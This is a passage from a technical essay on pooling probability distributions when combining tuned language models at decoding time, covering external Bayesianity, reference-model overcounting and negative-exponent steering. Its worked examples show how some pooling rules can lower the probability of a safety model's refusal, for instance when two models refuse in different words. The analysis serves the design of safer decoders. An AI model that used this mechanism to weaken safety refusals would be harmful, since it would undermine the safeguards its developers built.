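Razo and Cohen argue that the right exponent depends on what the inputs are. If two distributions are equally trusted opinions on the same question, each should have an exponent of one half, so that a repeated opinion changes nothing. If they are separate factors in one calculation, each should have an exponent of one, so that a flat second factor changes nothing. The logarithmic pool fails the second requirement, since pooling the helpfulness model with a flat distribution at equal weights lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.90 to 0.68. Tuned language models fit neither description well, because each one partly repeats the reference model and partly adds a new factor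 from its own reward.

### Independent evidence justifies multiplication

Dietrich and List describe a case in which people who agree should be more certain as a group than each is alone. Suppose each expert on a climate panel assigns probability 0.9 to the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold. If they all studied the same data, the panel's probability should also be 0.9. But if each expert started from a much lower probability and raised it because of separate, private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one expert, so its probability should exceed 0.9.

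The axiom of individualwise Bayesianity captures this. If one member learns a fact and updates by multiplying its probability for each outcome $t$ by a likelihood $L(t)$ and rescaling, the pooled distribution must update in the same way, as if the group had learned the fact after pooling. For example, if a new fact divides the safety model's odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" by 10, the product's odds also fall by a factor of 10, but the odds in an equally weighted logarithmic pool fall only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

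Dietrich and List prove that the only rules that satisfy the axiom are those of the form

$$p(t) \propto P_0(t)\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)$$

where $P_0$ is a fixed distribution. They call this multiplicative pooling. The proof starts with every member holding a flat distribution and defines $P_0$ as whatever the rule then returns. Changing the first member's distribution from flat to $p_1$ is the same as updating it with the likelihood $L = p_1$, so the axiom requires the pooled distribution to gain a factor of $p_1$. Repeating the step for each of the other members produces the whole product.

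A flat $P_0$ gives the ordinary product of experts, which suits members who share no background information. If all $K$ members start from the same prior $p$ and none has private evidence, the group should still hold $p$. The rule multiplies $K$ copies of $p$ by $P_0$, so the result equals $p$ only if $P_0$ is proportional to $1/p^{K-1}$.

Without this correction, the product can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people, two doctors each see one positive result from independent tests, and each estimates a probability of about 1%. Multiplying and rescaling their distributions gives about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the general population even though both tests were positive, because the product counts the low prior twice. Dividing once by the prior gives the correct answer, about 9%.

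Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, work out how much evidence is kept with different exponents. Two people start with the same flat distribution over the possible biases of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling their distributions with exponents of one half gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, while exponents of one give the same result as seeing 100 heads in 200. Both results peak at a bias of one half, but the logarithmic pool, which uses the exponents of one half, discards half the data. In a group of 50 people with equal weights, it would count each toss as one fiftieth of a toss.

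However, with exponents of one, pooling more than once counts earlier evidence twice. In another of their examples, two people each toss once, pool, toss again and pool again. The true record is one head in four tosses, but the second round of pooling counts the first two tosses twice, so the result is equivalent to two heads in six. With exponents of one half, the proportion stays at one in four. A language-model decoder normally avoids this problem because it combines the original models afresh at every token. The problem would arise if a developer trained a new model to imitate the product and then multiplied that model with the original ones.

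Correlated evidence also undermines the axiom. Dietrich and List note that if two members' private facts overlap, the combined strength of those facts is not the product of the two likelihoods. If several but not all members share a piece of information, neither the logarithmic pool nor the simple product is right, and the group needs a more complicated rule.

### Evidence that rules outcomes out

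The logarithmic pool perfectly combines private evidence that only rules out outcomes. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider people who share a prior and each learn that the truth lies within some set of outcomes. Each person sets the probability of the excluded outcomes to zero and rescales the rest. Baccelli and Stewart prove that pooling these distributions logarithmically gives the same result as updating the prior on everyone's evidence. This holds for any positive weights that sum to one, so giving the best-informed person a very small weight doesn't change the result.

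Among the outcomes that nobody has ruled out, each person's probabilities are a constant multiple of the prior, so a geometric mean with weights that sum to one returns the prior on those outcomes, up to a constant. Any excluded outcome stays at zero. Suppose the prior over four outcomes is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and one person rules out the fourth outcome while another rules out the third.

| Outcome | Prior | First person | Second person | Prior given all the evidence | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product |
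|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The linear pool still gives positive probability to outcomes that an expert knows to be false. The product rules these out but counts the prior twice, so it exaggerates the difference in probability between the two remaining outcomes.

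Pettigrew and Weisberg raise several objections to treating the theorem as an argument for logarithmic pooling. The harmonic mean has the same property. Pooling also requires people to disclose their probability for every outcome, when it would be easier to say which outcomes they have ruled out. And if people begin with different priors, the logarithmic pool blends those priors as well as the evidence, which may be a drawback for someone who wants only the evidence.

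The main difficulty for language models is that a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Reward training raises or lowers the probabilities of responses by finite factors, so it resembles the coin tosses more than the exclusions. If safety training makes a response less probable by a factor of 180, a weight of one half weakens that factor to about 13. The theorem would apply more directly to filters that each forbid certain tokens and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

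### Counting the reference model more than once

Tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for a whole response $y$ by an exponential of the reward. The product of $K$ tuned models is therefore

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^K \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_i(y)\Big)$$

The rewards add up as intended, but the reference model appears $K$ times. The correction is the one that Dietrich and List derive for a shared prior. Dividing by the $(K-1)$th power of the reference model leaves a single copy:

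$$\frac{\prod_i \pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{K-1}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_i(y)\Big)$$

In the middle expression, the reference model appears once, and each tuned model contributes only the ratio by which tuning changed its probabilities. Where tuning changed nothing, the ratio is constant and has no effect after rescaling, so it acts like one of Hinton's vague experts.

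Suppose the reference model in the running example gives "Sure" 0.50 and the other two tokens 0.25 each. On a question where neither kind of tuning made any difference, both tuned models would give the same figures. The corrected product would leave "Sure" at 0.50, but the plain product would raise it to 0.67, or to 0.94 with five such models. The plain product would therefore make the text more predictable for reasons unrelated to helpfulness or safety.

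On the risky request, the correction changes the plain product's probabilities from 0.154, 0.769 and 0.077 to 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. "Sure" loses probability because the reference model gives it twice the probability of "Sorry", and the plain product counts that ratio twice. A developer who multiplies models to strengthen a safety objective may also strengthen the reference model's tendency to comply.

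The equally weighted logarithmic pool also contains one copy of the reference model, but it averages the rewards, whereas the corrected product adds them. Adding $K$ rewards with a penalty of β is equivalent to averaging them with a penalty of β/$K$. If the developer chose β to keep each tuned model close to the reference model, the corrected product will be further from the reference model than they intended. The corrected product also does not correct for overlap between the rewards. If two reward functions both favour polite responses, for example, politeness counts twice, much as correlated evidence does in a group of experts.

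Dietrich and List extend their correction to members with different priors, which suggests a rule for models tuned from different reference models. A decoder would divide each tuned model's probabilities by those of its own reference model, multiply the ratios, and multiply the result by an equally weighted logarithmic pool of the reference models. The developer would therefore need every reference model as well as the tuned ones. As with the logarithmic pool, these identities hold for whole responses and are only approximate when applied to next-token distributions.

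### Negative exponents

Dividing by the reference model gives that model a negative exponent, $-(K-1)$. Other decoding rules use negative exponents to remove a behaviour. DExperts (2021) steers a base model away from toxic text using an expert model tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" model tuned on toxic text. It adds α times the expert's logits to the base model's logits and subtracts α times the anti-expert's.

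Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same arithmetic to make a model disregard what it knows. Their concern is finance, where a test of a model's forecasts on past data is worthless if the model remembers what happened. They tune one small model on material to forget and another on material to retain. If $P$ is the large model's next-token distribution, their main rule, divergence decoding, is

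$$\hat{p}(t) \propto P(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{retain}}(t)}{p_{\text{forget}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They present this as a product of two experts, the large model and the ratio. The ratio is not a probability distribution, but Hinton had noted that an expert can be any positive function. The exponents 1, α and −α sum to one, so combining three identical models would give the same distribution as each model alone.

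In one experiment, Merchant and Levy used pairs of models with about 4 billion parameters to guide a model with 27 billion. The large model became much less likely to name company takeovers that it had memorised. With α set to 2, its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 77.94 to 77.58.

The method depends on the two small models differing only in the intended way. Merchant and Levy report that differences in format can disrupt it. For example, after the "1." that starts a list, one small model might predict a company's ticker symbol while the other predicts different formatting. The ratio then reflects formatting differences, and the output can become unstable.

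### Why implementations add a plausibility cut-off

A negative exponent can also make a nonsensical token likely, because dividing by a tiny probability produces a huge factor. Suppose the large model and the retain model each give such a token a probability of 0.00001, and the forget model gives it 0.000000001. The retain model's probability is then 10,000 times the forget model's. If this ratio is about one for every other token and α is 1, the nonsensical token's final probability is about 9%. With α at 1.5, it is about 91%.

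All three models assign the token a probability near zero. The differences between these probabilities may be noise, since training text contains few examples from which to learn how improbable such a token should be. The corrected product has the same weakness, which grows with the number of models. With five tuned models, the reference model's exponent is −4, so an error that makes one of its small probabilities ten times too small multiplies the result by 10,000 before rescaling.

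Implementations therefore often restrict the choice to tokens that are plausible under the base model. DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before adding the other models' logits. A common cut-off keeps only tokens with at least some fraction, such as a tenth, of the most probable token's probability, and so would exclude the nonsensical token whatever the ratio.

Merchant and Levy also test a rule without this inflation. At each step it forbids the $k$ tokens that the forget model favours most strongly over the retain model, and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. It generally prevented word-for-word recall better than the ratio did, but was worse at removing knowledge the model could express in answers to questions. With $k$ at 250, the general-knowledge score fell to 75.09, possibly because the rule forbids that many tokens at every step, even when the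 two small models barely differ.

A cut-off can also remove a token the developer wants. If the helpfulness model in the running example were the base model, a cut-off at a tenth of its highest probability would be 0.09. That model gives "Sorry" and "However" 0.05 each, so only "Sure" would remain, and the safety model could no longer affect the choice. The developer could avoid this by discarding only tokens that fall below the cut-off in both models. "Sorry" would then remain, because the safety model gives it 0.90.

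## External Bayesianity: pooling before or after a common update

A developer who combines several models often wants to adjust all of them in the same way, for example by making each one less likely to open a response with "Sure". The adjustment can go into every model before pooling or into the pooled distribution afterwards. External Bayesianity is the axiom that both orders give the same result. Let $L(t)$ be a positive factor for each token $t$, and let $p^L$ be the distribution that results from multiplying each $p(t)$ by $L(t)$ and rescaling. A pooling rule $F$ satisfies the axiom if, for all distributions and all such factors,

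$$F(p_1^L,\dots,p_K^L) = F(p_1,\dots,p_K)^L$$

In the original setting, the members are people who have all learned the same fact, and $L(t)$ is the likelihood of that fact.

According to RAND's summary, Madansky wanted a group to look like a single Bayesian to an outsider. A group that breaks the axiom will sometimes not look like one, because its forecast after a piece of news will not follow by Bayes' rule from its forecast before. Dietrich and List add that whoever controls the news can manipulate such a group's forecast by choosing whether to release the news before or after the members pool. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, cite Raiffa's examples of members who try to gain influence by insisting that the group record their opinions before an experiment's outcome is known. They also repeat Genest's point that the members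 of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again once the data arrive.

The argument from manipulation matters little in decoding, because language models have no interests that the order of pooling and updating could serve. The practical argument still applies, because if the order makes no difference, an engineer can apply a shared penalty once, to the pooled distribution, without changing the individual models.

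### The weights must sum to one

Take a weighted product whose weights sum to $s$. Updating every member first and updating the pool afterwards give, before rescaling,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} \big(L(t)\,p_i(t)\big)^{w_i} = L(t)^{s}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)^{w_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(t)\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)^{w_i}$$

Pooling before the update and pooling after it give the same distribution after rescaling only if $L(t)^{s-1}$ is the same for every token. If $L(t)$ varies between tokens, this requires $s = 1$. Each member's normaliser cancels in the rescaling because it does not depend on $t$.

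In the running example, suppose the common factor is 0.1 for "Sure" and 1 for the other two tokens. The table shows the resulting probability of "Sure" when both pools use equal weights.

| Rule | No update | Update each model, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.455 | 0.237 | 0.077 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.254 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Product of experts | 0.154 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |

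Under the linear pool, "Sure" ends up about three times as probable when the penalty is applied to each model before pooling as when it is applied afterwards. The helpfulness model gives "Sure" so much probability that dividing its odds by 10 still leaves it at 0.474. The safety model's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which hardly affects the average. Moving the penalty from one side of the pooling step to the other would therefore change the system's behaviour considerably, even if every setting stayed the same.

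The product of experts, by contrast, overcounts a common update. Its exponents sum to the number of models, so with two models, a factor of 0.1 applied to both becomes 0.01 in the product. Razo and Cohen defend a product rule for combining separate factors of one calculation, but acknowledge that their rule fails external Bayesianity for this reason.

Whether the factor should be counted twice depends on where it comes from. If one safety classifier supplies it for both models, the system has a single piece of evidence and should use it once. If two classifiers with independent errors each return 0.1, the system has two pieces of evidence, and the combined factor of 0.01 is right. Dietrich and List give this as the reason external Bayesianity is no longer compelling when members hold private information. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) likewise restricts the axiom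 to submodels that share one likelihood, and excludes the case where each has its own data.

The corrected product divides the product of the $K$ tuned models by the $(K-1)$th power of the reference model, so its exponents sum to one. It satisfies external Bayesianity if the common factor multiplies the reference model as well. If a developer penalises "Sure" only in the $K$ tuned models, the penalty counts $K$ times.

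### Reweighting the linear pool

A supporter of the linear pool can reply that the comparison holds the weights fixed when they ought to change. Let $N_i = \sum_t L(t)\,p_i(t)$ be the number by which model $i$ divides when it rescales after the update. Then

$$L(t)\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,p_i(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i N_i\, p_i^L(t)$$

Updating the linear pool therefore gives the same result as pooling the updated models after multiplying each weight by that model's normaliser and rescaling the weights to sum to one. In the example, the normalisers are 0.19 for the helpfulness model and 0.991 for the safety model, so the weights change from one half each to 0.161 and 0.839. With these weights, pooling the updated models gives "Sure" a probability of 0.077, the same as pooling first and then updating.

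The new weights have a natural interpretation in Bayesian model averaging, where each weight is the probability that the corresponding model is the true one. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the linear pool has the same form. When $L$ is a likelihood, $N_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to the new fact. Multiplying by $N_i$ therefore applies Bayes' rule to the question of which model is true, and models that gave the fact a higher probability gain weight relative to the others.

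This is harder to defend when the weights express a user's preferences, since the tokens the decoder picks are not evidence about those preferences. A linear pool of whole responses picks one model at random and lets it write everything. Once the response has begun with "Sure", the probability that the helpfulness model is writing is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.01), or 0.989. The safety model then has almost no influence on the rest of the response, when that influence may matter most. A logarithmic pool of whole responses keeps both weights at one half however the response begins, because the members' probabilities for "Sure" are constants that cancel in rescaling.

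### Which rules satisfy the axiom

*LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for eliciting and combining prior distributions, gives external Bayesianity as a reason for using the logarithmic pool and calls the pool the only rule with this property. The theorems behind this claim have conditions, some of which matter for decoding.

Genest's theorem of 1984 singles out the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that sum to one. According to Faria and Smith, it applies to continuous quantities, such as a temperature or a price, and a vocabulary of tokens is not one. Two years later, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, extended the result to cover discrete outcomes. In Faria and Smith's statement of it, there must be at least four outcomes, or groups of outcomes, with positive probability. The pooled value at $x$ may also depend, apart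 from rescaling, only on $x$ itself and on the members' values at $x$. The externally Bayesian rules are then

$$p(x) \propto g(x)\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i = 1$$

where $g$ is any fixed, bounded, positive function.

A sketch of the argument for a finite vocabulary starts from the pool's odds between two tokens $a$ and $b$, which by the second condition depend only on the members' probabilities for those tokens. Under the axiom, a common factor that changes only a third token, $c$, must leave these odds unchanged. But rescaling multiplies each member's probabilities for $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which depends on how much probability that member gave to $c$. With a fourth token, this factor can vary freely from member to member. The pool's odds can therefore depend only on the members' odds between $a$ and $b$.

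For the pool and for each member, the odds of $a$ to $c$ are the odds of $a$ to $b$ times the odds of $b$ to $c$. Barring very irregular functions, the pool's odds of $a$ to $b$ must therefore be a product of powers of the members' odds, times a constant $g(a)/g(b)$. A common update that applies a factor of 0.1 to $a$ alone multiplies every member's odds of $a$ to $b$ by 0.1. External Bayesianity requires the pool's odds to change by the same factor, so the powers sum to one.

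The running example has only three tokens, too few for the theorem, but any real vocabulary has enough. The condition on the pooled value at $x$, which Faria and Smith call strong and rather arbitrary, is more restrictive. It rules out any decoder whose score for $x$ depends on the probabilities of other tokens, such as one with a plausibility cut-off at a fraction of the highest probability.

The theorem allows negative weights when the number of outcomes is finite. With infinitely many outcomes, dividing by ever smaller probabilities can make the total infinite, and the result then cannot be normalized. A vocabulary is finite, so the steering rules with exponents of 1, α and −α are externally Bayesian too. Satisfying the axiom therefore does not prevent negative exponents from promoting nonsensical tokens.

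**The function $g$.** A non-constant $g$ multiplies every pooled result by a fixed preference among outcomes. This does not interfere with a later multiplication by $L$, but it does conflict with unanimity. If all members hold the same distribution $p$, the product of powers returns $p$, and the whole rule returns $g(x)\,p(x)$ after rescaling. This equals $p$ for every $p$ only if $g$ is constant. Suppose $g$ is 0.1 for "Sure" and 1 elsewhere, and both members hold the helpfulness model's distribution. The pool then gives "Sure" a probability of 0.474, although both members give it 0.90. Faria and Smith find $g$ difficult to interpret for a group of experts and set it to one by requiring unanimity. In a decoder, $g$ could serve as a safety penalty that belongs to no single model.

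### Weights that depend on the forecasts or the outcome

Without the condition on the pooled value at $x$, other rules also satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity. Dietrich and List note that the weights may depend on the members' distributions, as long as a common update leaves the weights unchanged. They conclude that the logarithmic pool still lacks a fully compelling set of axioms, because the additional conditions that make it unique are technical.

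Such a rule is easy to construct for two language models. A common factor changes both models' odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" in the same proportion, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. In the running example, the helpfulness model's odds are 1,620 times the safety model's. A decoder could give the safety model a weight of 0.8 whenever this ratio exceeds 100 and a weight of one half otherwise, and still satisfy the axiom for positive factors. Weights based on each model's confidence would violate the axiom, because a common factor changes the models' confidence by different amounts.

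Roche proposes weights that vary with the outcome. One outcome $x_0$ serves as a fixed point of comparison, and the pool combines the members' odds of each other outcome against it:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x_0)}\right)^{w_i(x)}$$

The rule is externally Bayesian if the weights sum to one for every $x$ other than $x_0$. Let $x_0$ be "Sorry", and give the safety model a weight of 0.8 for "Sure" and 0.5 for "However". The pooled probabilities are then 0.036 for "Sure", 0.733 for "Sorry" and 0.232 for "However". A developer could use such weights to let the safety model dominate only for tokens that matter to safety. But the result depends on which token is the point of comparison, $x_0$, and there is no obvious choice in a large vocabulary.

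### Rewards, masks and temperatures in a decoder

The axiom applies most directly to a shared reward. Suppose one scoring function gives each candidate token a reward $r(t)$, and the decoder adds $r(t)/\beta$ to every model's logit for that token. The weighted sum of logits then rises by $r(t)/\beta$, so the developer can run the scorer once and add the reward after pooling.

Training can also act as a common update. If a developer trains each finished model further on the same additional reward $R(y)$, with a penalty for moving away from that model's starting point, the ideal result multiplies each model's probability for a response $y$ by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Logarithmically pooling the retrained models over whole responses then gives the same distribution as pooling the original models first and applying the same training to the pool. As with the earlier identities, real training only approximates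 this ideal.

A shared mask forbids the same tokens in every model, for instance to keep the output in a required format. It multiplies each probability by zero or one. Since raising zero or one to a positive power leaves it unchanged, masking before or after pooling gives the same result for every weighted product with positive exponents, including the plain product. Roche regards this as an essential property of logarithmic pooling and external Bayesianity as a stronger one. The linear pool lacks both properties. If the mask forbids "Sure", the linear pool gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.705 when the models apply the mask before pooling and 0.872 when the decoder applies it afterwards. The logarithmic pool gives 0.760 in both cases.

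The mask must be the same for every model. If each model instead drops the tokens whose probability is below a tenth of its own highest, the helpfulness model keeps only "Sure" and the safety model keeps only "Sorry" and "However". The two models then have no token in common, so every product is zero and the logarithmic pool is undefined. A negative power of zero is also undefined, so if any weights are negative, the decoder should apply the mask after pooling.

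A decoder divides all logits by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, so values below one sharpen the distribution. External Bayesianity does not cover this step, because raising each distribution to the power $1/T$ multiplies different models' distributions by different factors. Temperature still commutes with the logarithmic pool, because dividing every logit by $T$ divides their weighted sum by $T$. With $T = 0.5$ and two equally weighted models, either order gives the product of experts. The linear pool's most probable token depends on the order. Sharpening the models first gives "Sure" 0.4970 and "Sorry" 0.4965, while sharpening the pool gives "Sure" 0.473 and "Sorry" 0.516.

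The order of the adjustments still matters. If the decoder adds a reward before dividing by $T$, the reward is divided too, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles it. Giving each model its own temperature $T_i$ changes the exponents to $w_i/T_i$, which generally don't sum to one, so a reward added before this step is multiplied by their sum.

Some shared instructions set a token's probability to a target instead of multiplying its odds by a factor. This is similar to Jeffrey conditioning, a way to update when experience changes the probability of an event without making it certain. For discrete distributions, Wagner (2010) shows that external Bayesianity is equivalent to commuting with Jeffrey conditioning when the update is given as ratios of new to old odds, but not when it is given as new probabilities. Dividing the odds of "Sure" by 10 therefore commutes with logarithmic pooling, but setting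 its probability to 0.10 does not. If each model sets "Sure" to 0.10 and keeps the proportions of the other tokens, the logarithmic pool gives "Sure" a probability of 0.111. A developer who needs an exact limit should impose it after pooling.

### Who receives the update

External Bayesianity covers only updates that reach every member. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) classifies it as one of six requirements. These differ in whether all members, one member or any subgroup learns something, and in whether the information only rules out outcomes or also changes the relative probabilities of the rest. The table shows which weighted products meet each requirement when all members give positive probability to at least one common outcome.

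| Who learns it | The information only excludes outcomes | The information can be any likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All members | At least one positive weight | Weights sum to one |
| One member | All weights positive | Every weight equals one |
| Any subgroup | All weights positive | No rule |

These are the only suitable rules if the pool must also be flat when every member's distribution is flat. Most of the cases also require the pool to vary continuously with the members' probabilities. The entry for one member and any likelihood corresponds to individualwise Bayesianity, which leads to the product of experts.

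The impossibility in the last row has a short proof. Suppose an externally Bayesian rule also handled updates to one member correctly. Giving the same factor $L$ to each of the $K$ members in turn would multiply the pool by $L$ each time, and so by $L^K$ in total. But external Bayesianity requires the pool to change by only $L$ when every member receives $L$. A developer who uses graded penalties therefore has to choose between a logarithmic pool, which applies a shared penalty once but weakens one that only the safety model receives, and a product, which applies the safety model's own penalty in full but applies a shared one $K$ times. Masks avoid the conflict, because applying the same mask repeatedly has no further effect.

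Dietrich's result for common updates also rules out weights that depend on the members' distributions. Classic versions of the axiom consider only positive factors, but his also allows zeros. If a mask forbids "Sure", the rule that sets the safety model's weight from the models' odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" has no odds to compare, so the weight could differ depending on whether the mask is applied before or after pooling. Requiring the pool to commute with both masks and graded factors leaves only the logarithmic pool with fixed weights.

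### Lindley's objection and conditional pooling

Lindley objected in 1985 that it seems perverse for a group to fix its weights in advance. Faria and Smith agree that the group should shift weight towards the better forecasters as evidence about the members' relative expertise comes in. But if the evidence that updates the forecasts also changes the weights, logarithmic pooling before the update will generally give a different result from pooling after it.

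Faria and Smith's answer is to stop pooling the whole joint distribution at once. The members first agree on an order for the variables and on which earlier variables directly influence each later one. They then pool each conditional distribution separately with a logarithmic pool:

$$p(x_j \mid a_j) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x_j \mid a_j)^{w_{ij}(a_j)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{ij}(a_j) = 1$$

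$a_j$ stands for the values of the variables that influence $x_j$. For example, a meteorologist and an agronomist might forecast rainfall and then the harvest given the rainfall. The meteorologist's weight could be 0.8 for rainfall and 0.3 for the harvest, with the harvest weight rising to 0.5 in a drought. A pool of the joint distribution would have to give each expert a single weight for both questions.

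The scheme satisfies a weaker form of the axiom, which requires pooling and updating to commute for each conditional distribution, and only for data that leave the agreed pattern of influences intact. Faria and Smith prove that the whole joint distribution is also the same whether the group pools or updates first, provided that it updates the variables in reverse order and that the weights for each variable depend only on the variables that influence it. They note that the pool is externally Bayesian in the strict sense only when all the variables are independent.

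Token-level pooling has the same form. The variables are the successive tokens, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones, and the conditional distributions to pool are the next-token distributions. Faria and Smith's restriction on the data disappears because no independence between tokens is assumed, so new data can't break such an assumption. Different orders of the variables give different families of pools, but left-to-right generation fixes the order. A decoder may therefore change the weights at every token according to the text so far. For example, it could raise the safety model's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 once the user mentions explosives, and applying a shared factor to the next token's probabilities would still give the same result before or after pooling.

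The analogy no longer holds when the factor depends on the whole response. Suppose that after "Sure" the response can be harmful or harmless, and that the helpfulness model gives the harmful continuation a probability of 0.8 while the safety model gives it 0.1. A shared factor of 0.1 applies only to harmful responses. If each model updates its own distribution over whole responses, the helpfulness model's odds for "Sure" are multiplied by 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 and the safety model's by 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91. The first-token factors therefore differ between the models, although the factor on whole responses is the same. Pooling the updated first-token distributions with equal weights gives "Sure" a probability of 0.146.

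Pooling first gives a different probability for "Sure". The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives the harmful continuation a probability of 0.4, so the factor for "Sure" is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.64, and its probability falls from 0.254 to 0.179. Faria and Smith's backward procedure makes the two orders agree by having both models use the group's factor of 0.64 in place of their own 0.28 and 0.91. A decoder following this procedure would need the pool's distribution over complete continuations of every candidate token. It could estimate this by sampling from the pool, but that would require running every model many times for each token it writes.

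## Unanimity and marginalisation: what survives when the models agree

If two models each assign a probability of 0.91 to refusing, a developer would expect the combined system to refuse about nine times in ten. A linear pool always does. A logarithmic pool can refuse far less often, because the two models may spread that probability over different wordings. Whether agreement survives pooling depends on what the models agree about: a whole distribution, the order of two tokens, the probability of one token, or the probability of a group of tokens.

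### Four kinds of agreement

When all the models give the same distribution, the linear and logarithmic pools both return it unchanged, so they satisfy the axiom of unanimity. The product of experts generally returns a sharper version of that distribution.

The logarithmic pool also preserves agreement about order. Because it averages log-odds, it ranks token $a$ above token $b$ whenever every model does, provided no weight is negative. Negative weights can reverse the order. Suppose one model gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of $a$ and another gives 16 to 1. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the pooled odds are $2^{1.5}/16^{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so the pool ranks $b$ above $a$, although both models do the opposite.

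*Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling* (1984) derives the pool from a single axiom about relative likelihoods, called relative propensity consistency. The axiom leads to a geometric mean with positive weights that sum to one. It also covers functions that are not probability distributions, such as vague priors.

Agreement about the probability of one token need not survive. In the running example, the models give "However" 0.05 and 0.09, and the equally weighted logarithmic pool gives it 0.179. Exact agreement does not help. If every model gives a token the probability $c$, its weighted geometric mean is also $c$, and rescaling gives

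$$p_{\text{log}}(t) = \frac{c}{Z}$$

With non-negative weights, $Z$ is at most one, so the pool can raise the agreed probability but never lower it. The more the models' distributions over the other tokens differ, the smaller $Z$ is and the more the agreed token's probability rises. A low probability under both of two models therefore does not limit a token's probability in the pool.

Agreement about a group of tokens can fail in either direction. The table compares the three rules, with non-negative weights in both pools.

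| The models agree on | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | Kept | Kept | Sharpened, unless flat |
| Which of two tokens is likelier | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The probability of one token | Kept | Kept or raised | Can rise or fall |
| The probability of a group of tokens | Kept | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

### Two models that refuse in different words

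Suppose a response can start with the token "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure", and the first two both begin a refusal. One model nearly always refuses with "Sorry" and the other with "Unfortunately".

| Token | Model A | Model B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| "Sure" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.322 |

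Both models refuse with probability 0.91, and so does the linear pool. The equally weighted logarithmic pool refuses with probability only 0.678 and otherwise opens with "Sure". Each of the two refusals has probability 0.90 under one model and 0.01 under the other, so the geometric mean reduces it to 0.095. "Sure" has probability 0.09 under both models, so the geometric mean leaves it at 0.09, and rescaling then raises it to 0.322.

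Stronger disagreement about the wording makes this worse. If each model gives its less favoured refusal a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and its favoured one 0.909, it still refuses with probability 0.91, but the pool now gives "Sure" 0.60. The pool therefore makes complying likelier than refusing, although both models make refusing likelier. When the models agree about which of two single tokens is likelier, the pool always preserves that order.

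A general formula shows where the probability goes. Let $G$ be a group of tokens and $G^c$ all the others. Write $p_i(t \mid G)$ for the probability model $i$ gives to $t$ once it has settled on the group, and define the overlap of the models within the group as

$$A(G) = \sum_{t \in G}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t \mid G)^{w_i}$$

The overlap is one when the models agree on how to choose within the group and smaller when they disagree. Splitting each $p_i(t)$ into $p_i(G)\,p_i(t \mid G)$ gives

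$$\frac{p_{\text{log}}(G)}{p_{\text{log}}(G^c)} = \prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_i(G)}{p_i(G^c)}\right)^{w_i}\times\frac{A(G)}{A(G^c)}$$

The first factor pools the probabilities that the models assign to the group as a whole. The second lowers the pooled probability of whichever group has the smaller overlap. In the table, the first factor alone gives odds of 10.1 to 1 for refusing. The overlap is 0.209 among the refusals and 1 for "Sure", the only way to comply, so the odds fall to 2.1 to 1. If the models had disagreed as much about how to comply as about how to refuse, the two overlaps would have cancelled and the pool would have refused with probability 0.91.

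Whether this is a fault depends on what the disagreement within the group means. Suppose a patient asks two models for a dose. One gives "5" a probability of 0.90 and "50" a probability of 0.01, the other reverses these figures, and both give "Ask" (as in "Ask a pharmacist") 0.09. The numbers match the table, so the logarithmic pool raises "Ask" to 0.322. The models agree on naming a dose but not on which dose. Unlike two ways of saying no, the two doses conflict, so it is sensible for the pool to shift probability towards "Ask", which neither model nearly rules out.

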